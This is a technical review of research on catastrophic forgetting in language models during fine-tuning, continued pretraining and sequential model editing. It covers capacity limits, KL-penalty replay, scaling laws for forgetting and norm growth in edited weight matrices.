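To test whether a model that no longer gives the right birthplaces for 1,000 people still stores something about them, a researcher could retrain one copy on those birthplaces and another on the birthplaces of 1,000 unfamiliar people, using the same sentence templates and mix of cities. Both copies have to come from the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change how fast a model learns anything. If the old facts take 20 passes and the unfamiliar ones take 50, the weights still hold something useful about the old facts, but if both take 50, the test gives no evidence that anything survived. Psychologists call the time saved in relearning "savings", and Palit and colleagues note that early neural networks show it too.

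The test needs both removal and relearning because a fact can be present but slow to relearn, and removal can fail even when the facts survive, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment.

None of the studies in this section ran the whole test. Palit and colleagues removed parts of the update but did not compare relearning speeds. The studies of capacity, scaling laws, continued pretraining and model editing report only higher loss or lower scores on old material. These results show forgetting, but we have to infer whether the knowledge is gone.

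### A small model with no room left

The best evidence that training overwrites stored knowledge comes from models with no spare capacity for new material. *Forgetting in Language Models* first trained transformers with 6 million weights on mixtures of English and Spanish web text, with different shares of Spanish, until the loss stopped improving. No mixture gave a low loss on both languages, so a network of this size apparently can't model both well, even when trained on both from the start.

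They then fine-tuned two pretrained models on Spanish. One had seen 20 tokens per weight in pretraining (about 120 million tokens), which is close to the most efficient use of a fixed computing budget. The other had seen 17,000 tokens per weight, or about 100 billion. To discourage forgetting, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = loss on Spanish + λ × KL(base model ‖ tuned model)

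The KL divergence was computed on text the base model had generated. The coefficient λ sets how strongly training penalizes changes in the model's predictions.

With the penalty, the briefly pretrained model got better at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily pretrained model got worse at English whenever it got better at Spanish, and changing λ only changed how much Spanish it gained and how much English it lost.

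A larger set of runs had the same result. The researchers varied how long they pretrained the 6-million-weight model, and separately compared models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss. Each model had up to 100 passes over the Spanish data to reach a target loss. Every model reached the target with a weak penalty, but forgot a great deal. When the penalty was strong, the small and heavily pretrained models forgot less but never reached the target.

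Lack of capacity explains this better than the size or rank of the update, neither of which the researchers measured. But long pretraining also makes models more sensitive to changes in their weights, so a model that misses a target within 100 passes may be hard to train even if it has capacity left. Comparing models of different sizes doesn't rule this out, because a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss and so is also less heavily pretrained. The mixture experiment is more convincing evidence for the capacity explanation because it didn't involve fine-tuning a fragile model.

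If the limit in the mixture experiment is real, no repair could restore all of the model's English without losing some of its Spanish. That would be stronger evidence of overwriting than an ordinary drop in scores. But the only reported results are loss values, which don't show which knowledge disappeared or whether the model would relearn English faster than a language it had never seen.

### How much a model can hold

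Published estimates cited in *Forgetting in Language Models* put the capacity of modern language models at 2 to 4 bits per weight. At that rate, the 6-million-weight model could hold 12 to 24 million bits, or 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Storing even a hundredth of a bit from each of its 100 billion pretraining tokens would have taken a billion bits, roughly 40 to 80 times its capacity.

The number of tokens per weight is only a rough guide to how full a model is. Thinking Machines estimates that each token carries at most about 1 bit, so even the 120 million tokens of the shorter run could contain five to ten times as much information as the model can hold. That model presumably had room to spare because it learns only a little of what is in the text during a short run. The researchers acknowledge that they used model size and pretraining loss as stand-ins for capacity and did not measure stored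 information directly.

The same arithmetic suggests that ordinary instruction tuning rarely runs out of storage capacity. At 2 bits per weight, Llama-2-7B can hold about 14 billion bits. The 73 million tokens of code instructions that Biderman and colleagues used would fill at most 73 million bits, or about 0.5% of that capacity. Even if the model were already full, training would need to overwrite only a small part of its stored knowledge. But the text in their 20-billion-token runs could in principle exceed the model's whole capacity.

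Small models built to run cheaply are more likely to be near their limit. Some have trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, more than three times as many as the heavily pretrained model in the Spanish experiment.

### Replaying the model's own text

Replay means mixing old material into new training. This normally requires storing old data, but a language model can generate text that resembles what it trained on. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, a model with 2 million weights learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. The forgetting disappeared when the researchers had a frozen copy of the model generate examples of the earlier tasks before each new task and included those examples in the training.

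The results were similar on more realistic data, with a model of 205 million weights pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and text from the model itself worked about as well as real pretraining text. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more, which is further evidence against the idea that a low rank protects old knowledge.

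The largest model the researchers tested was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they trained on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Meta has not published the model's pretraining data, but when they gave the model only the token that marks the start of a text, it produced passages like those in a pretraining corpus, including the opening of a clinical trial report and some Python code. A KL penalty on such passages almost eliminated the drop in scores on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge.

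The form of replay also mattered. The researchers tried substitute text from the public pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3. Llama forgot more when they trained it to predict this text in the ordinary way than it did with no replay, but it forgot almost nothing when they applied the KL penalty to the same text. They suggest that ordinary training made the model learn another new distribution, while the penalty only required its predictions to stay the same.

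If a model still learns a new task when a penalty for changing its old predictions prevents forgetting, it has enough capacity to learn the task and keep its old knowledge. A lack of capacity therefore doesn't explain what it forgets without the penalty. By this reasoning, most of the forgetting in the Verilog experiment was avoidable.

Replay also reduces the forgetting caused by high learning rates. The researchers pretrained 6-million-weight models to the same loss on English, then tuned them to the same loss on Spanish at different rates. Lower rates reduced forgetting, but the number of steps rose roughly in inverse proportion to the rate. Below a certain rate, going lower brought no further benefit. With replay, the model could train quickly at a high rate and still forget little. Higher rates usually produce larger updates, so a larger update may have preserved old knowledge here,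 but the researchers do not report how far the weights moved.

### Facts that erode one at a time

A model can also gradually lose knowledge while it still has room to store more. In experiments by Palit and colleagues, a common shift hides many facts together, but it is mostly reversible. Each old fact also drifts slowly in its own direction, and the researchers regard only this drift as catastrophic.

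In their network with two weight matrices, the size of the drift follows directly from the size of the update:

typical drift of an old fact ≈ √((1 − s)/d) × Frobenius norm of ΔW₁

Here d is the number of input dimensions and s is the share of each key's squared length that lies along the common direction. The part of a key specific to one fact points in a random direction, so the average drift depends on the update's Frobenius norm and not on its rank, as it does for any random input. The simulations used d = 128 and s = 0.5, which gives a drift of about one sixteenth of the norm. Measured drift followed the formula closely.

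Normalization can reverse the common shift, but nothing in training similarly reverses the individual drifts. They keep adding up as long as the new facts produce errors, and slow down only as those errors vanish. The resulting mistakes are not completely random. When the network answered an old question wrongly, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact.

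Several interventions that protect against the common shift did little for erosion. In the two-matrix network:

- Removing everything the update did along the common direction restored recall to 100% when it was lowest, but only to 91% after about 1,000 steps.
- Blocking changes along that direction throughout training prevented the collapse, but recall after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% without the block.
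- Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the final recall of the others only from 54% to 62%, although it had helped far more at the lowest point.

OLMo 2 1B shows a similar pattern. With the strongest direction of each update removed, its recall of the old facts was 7 to 9 points lower at step 400 than at step 80. The loss of recall that this removal can't reverse therefore grows as training continues.

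Some of that remainder may be hidden rather than overwritten, because the edit can miss facts that survive. In the researchers' small transformer, at the point where recall was lowest, the edit raised recall only to 57%, whereas subtracting the average change in answer scores had restored nearly everything. Relying on the edit alone would have meant wrongly counting about two fifths of the facts as overwritten. The remainder in OLMo meets the removal half of the test for this one edit, and a relearning comparison would show how much of it is gone.

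Erosion depends on the size of the update, which keeps growing as training continues. This is the report's clearest support for the claim that small updates spare old knowledge, but the formula comes from a two-matrix network and nobody has checked it in a full language model.

### Scaling laws for forgetting

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) fitted an early scaling law for forgetting. He tuned Llama 2 7B Chat for 260 steps using LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256, either on general instructions or on news articles published after the model's release.

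Forgetting, measured by how badly the tuned model predicted the base model's preferred next words on Wikipedia text, rose almost linearly as the loss on the new data fell. Each 0.1 drop in that loss added about 0.17 to forgetting when the model was trained on the instructions and about 0.11 when it was trained on the news articles. These linear fits explained 94.5% and 97.4% of the variation in forgetting. A power law in the number of steps and trained parameters explained only slightly more, at 96.0% and 97.7%. Rank and duration therefore seem to have mattered mainly because they determined how much the model learned.

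Kalajdzievski concluded that stopping early or training fewer parameters can't avoid forgetting. That holds for the runs in the study, but they did not include replay. Later work shows that with either replay or a lower learning rate, a model can learn without a corresponding increase in forgetting.

The measure also counts any change in the model's predictions as forgetting, including improvements. After 200 training steps on the instructions, the tuned model gave the same answers as the base model to difficult science questions only 67.2% of the time, though its accuracy had fallen only slightly, from 54.1% to 52.0%. It also refused 16 of 50 harmful requests, compared with 32 before tuning. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, ten examples were enough to restore refusals, so a loss of this kind is poor evidence of overwriting.

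Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, studied full fine-tuning on a larger scale. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights and tuned them on twelve kinds of text, using between 300,000 and 30 million new tokens and replaying up to 5% of pretraining text. They stopped each of the 1,500 runs where the loss on unseen text of the new kind was lowest. The rise in the loss on pretraining text followed

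rise = A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

where D is the number of new tokens, N the number of weights and p the share of replayed text. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. The formula predicted the final loss on pretraining text with an average error of about 0.5%.

For code from GitHub, the constants imply that ten times as much new data roughly doubles the first term, while a model ten times larger cuts it to about a quarter. With 30 million new tokens, the predicted rises are:

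| Model size | No replay | 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million weights | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 334 million weights | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 1.27 billion weights | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Bethune and colleagues suggest that model size matters because a small model has to divide its weights between old and new text, while a large one can learn the new text and keep most of what it knew. Their replay results make it doubtful that this explains all of the forgetting. Replaying 1% of pretraining text removed most of the predicted rise in pretraining loss and barely affected the lowest loss on the new text, so even the small models could keep more of what they knew while learning the new text about as well. Limited capacity may explain part of the forgetting that remains with replay.

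Replaying very little old text was enough to preserve existing knowledge. In one example, the model had seen only about 600,000 replayed tokens when it reached its best loss on the new text. That is about 0.01% of even the smallest model's pretraining text. This is far too little to reteach general knowledge, so replay must have worked by keeping existing knowledge in use.

More new data seems to have its effect by lengthening training. A model with more text to learn from trains for longer before it starts to overfit, and Bethune and colleagues say that it drifts further from the base model during that time. They don't report the size of the weight change, so their results can't separate the effect of longer training from that of larger updates. They used full fine-tuning in every run, so they didn't test the effect of rank.

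### Raising the learning rate again

Developers often continue pretraining a finished model on new raw text, for example to bring it up to date. Pretraining usually ends at a very low learning rate, so they have to raise the rate again for the model to learn quickly. Raising the rate can itself make the model lose knowledge, even when the new text doesn't conflict with anything it knows.

The constant E in Bethune and colleagues' formula is an estimate of that loss. They lowered the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak by the end of pretraining, then fine-tuned at a thirtieth of the peak, about three times the final pretraining rate. E was between 0.05 and 0.06 for all the kinds of text they list, regardless of model size or the amount of new data. They attribute E to the higher learning rate, which undoes part of the benefit of ending pretraining at a low one, and argue that the loss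 would occur even if the model kept training only on pretraining text.

In that case the model would have no new facts to store, so neither limited capacity nor interference from new facts could explain the loss of knowledge. Lowering the learning rate again at the end would probably recover much of it, but the experiments kept the rate constant, so they did not test this.

Further losses depend on the new data and on replay, which means mixing old text into the new training data. Bethune and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim and others that replaying a small percentage of old text also reduces forgetting in continued pretraining. Palit and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that higher learning rates increase forgetting.

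The last stages of pretraining lower the loss very slowly, so even a modest rise in loss can cancel out a large amount of computation. When Bethune and colleagues tuned small models on scientific papers, the rise cancelled up to 80% of the progress made in pretraining, apparently even with 1% replay. This figure is based on the computation needed to reach the same loss from scratch. It doesn't mean that the model lost 80% of its knowledge, or that recovering the old loss from the tuned weights would take that much computation.

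### Thousands of edits to the same matrices

Model editing changes individual facts without ordinary training. In the most common approach, which researchers call locate-then-edit, the editor picks a weight matrix in an early MLP layer and reads the vector k that represents the subject of the fact, such as "the United States". It then works out the output v that would make the model give the new answer, and adds

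ΔW = r kᵀ (k kᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹, where r = v − Wk

K₀ holds the vectors for a large sample of other subjects, and the term K₀K₀ᵀ keeps their outputs nearly unchanged. Each edit has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change can have.

A single edit can nevertheless ruin a model. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) describes this happening with the original code for ROME, an early editing method. Some edits produced a very large ΔW, and performance on other tasks collapsed immediately. A corrected version made updates that were orders of magnitude smaller, and GPT-J, an older open model, kept its general abilities through 5,000 sequential edits. Both versions made rank-one edits, so the size of the updates explains the difference better than their rank.

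A long sequence of edits can make a model collapse even if no single edit is disastrous. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. When they made the edits one after another, both methods failed after about 2,000, and the model lost general language ability as well as the edited facts. When they solved for all 10,000 edits together, the edits worked and the model kept its abilities. The same matrices could evidently hold all the new facts, so lack of capacity did not cause the collapse.

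They attribute the difference to how the changes add up. If an editor ignores its earlier edits, each new edit can be as large as the first, and the limit on the total change grows in proportion to the number of edits. If it also protects the earlier subjects, the limit on the nth edit shrinks roughly as 1/n. The limit on the total then grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is only about 9.8 after 10,000 terms. Solving for all the edits together keeps the total change within a fixed bound. Liu and colleagues derive a rule for making edits one at a time that gives the same result as this joint solution, apart from rounding errors.

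These upper limits assume that the correction r never exceeds a fixed size. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. As the edited matrix grew, the editor's target outputs v grew too, which made the matrix larger still. The matrix's norm rose exponentially with the number of edits, faster than Liu and colleagues' limits. Fixing the length of v at a value measured in the unedited model stopped this feedback.

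*Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) also reports that over 2,000 edits to GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, the norm of the edited matrices rose abnormally while the norms of the other matrices stayed constant, and performance on other tasks fell. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) argue that a larger norm gives the edited layers too much influence over the model's output. By limiting the norm and stopping each edit before it overfitted, they made 10,000 edits without lowering performance on other tasks. This is better evidence than the correlation that norm growth causes the damage, but it doesn't separate the effect of limiting the norm from the effect of stopping early.

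A growing update may cause damage because it becomes more likely to disturb particular directions in the weight matrices. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) finds that general abilities depend strongly on the directions with the largest singular values in the edited matrices, and that repeated edits gradually corrupt these directions. This fits the evidence from ordinary fine-tuning that changes to strong directions cause more forgetting.

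The effect of repeated edits depends on the editing method as well as the number of edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies editors that apply a particular kind of normalization throughout the sequence. In runs of 20,000 edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, early edits made later ones more stable. The number of edits seems to matter mainly when the method lets the changes accumulate.

Standard measures of editing can show none of the damage. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested five combinations of model and method with 1,000 edits each. Three of them ended with MMLU scores near 25%, the level expected from guessing, but the edit success rate stayed at 100%. MEMIT reduced a Mistral model to 24% on MMLU and left a Qwen model at 61%, so a method that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

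A model that scores no better than chance may still hold most of its old knowledge. Locate-then-edit methods change only a few matrices, so whatever the model stores in the others is still there, but later layers may no longer receive usable inputs. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* reports that the internal vectors in edited models move outside the range that later layers received in pretraining. Shrinking the edited matrices back towards their original norm, without restoring the base weights, would show how much of the collapse is reversible. Facts that still didn't return could then be tested with the relearning comparison.
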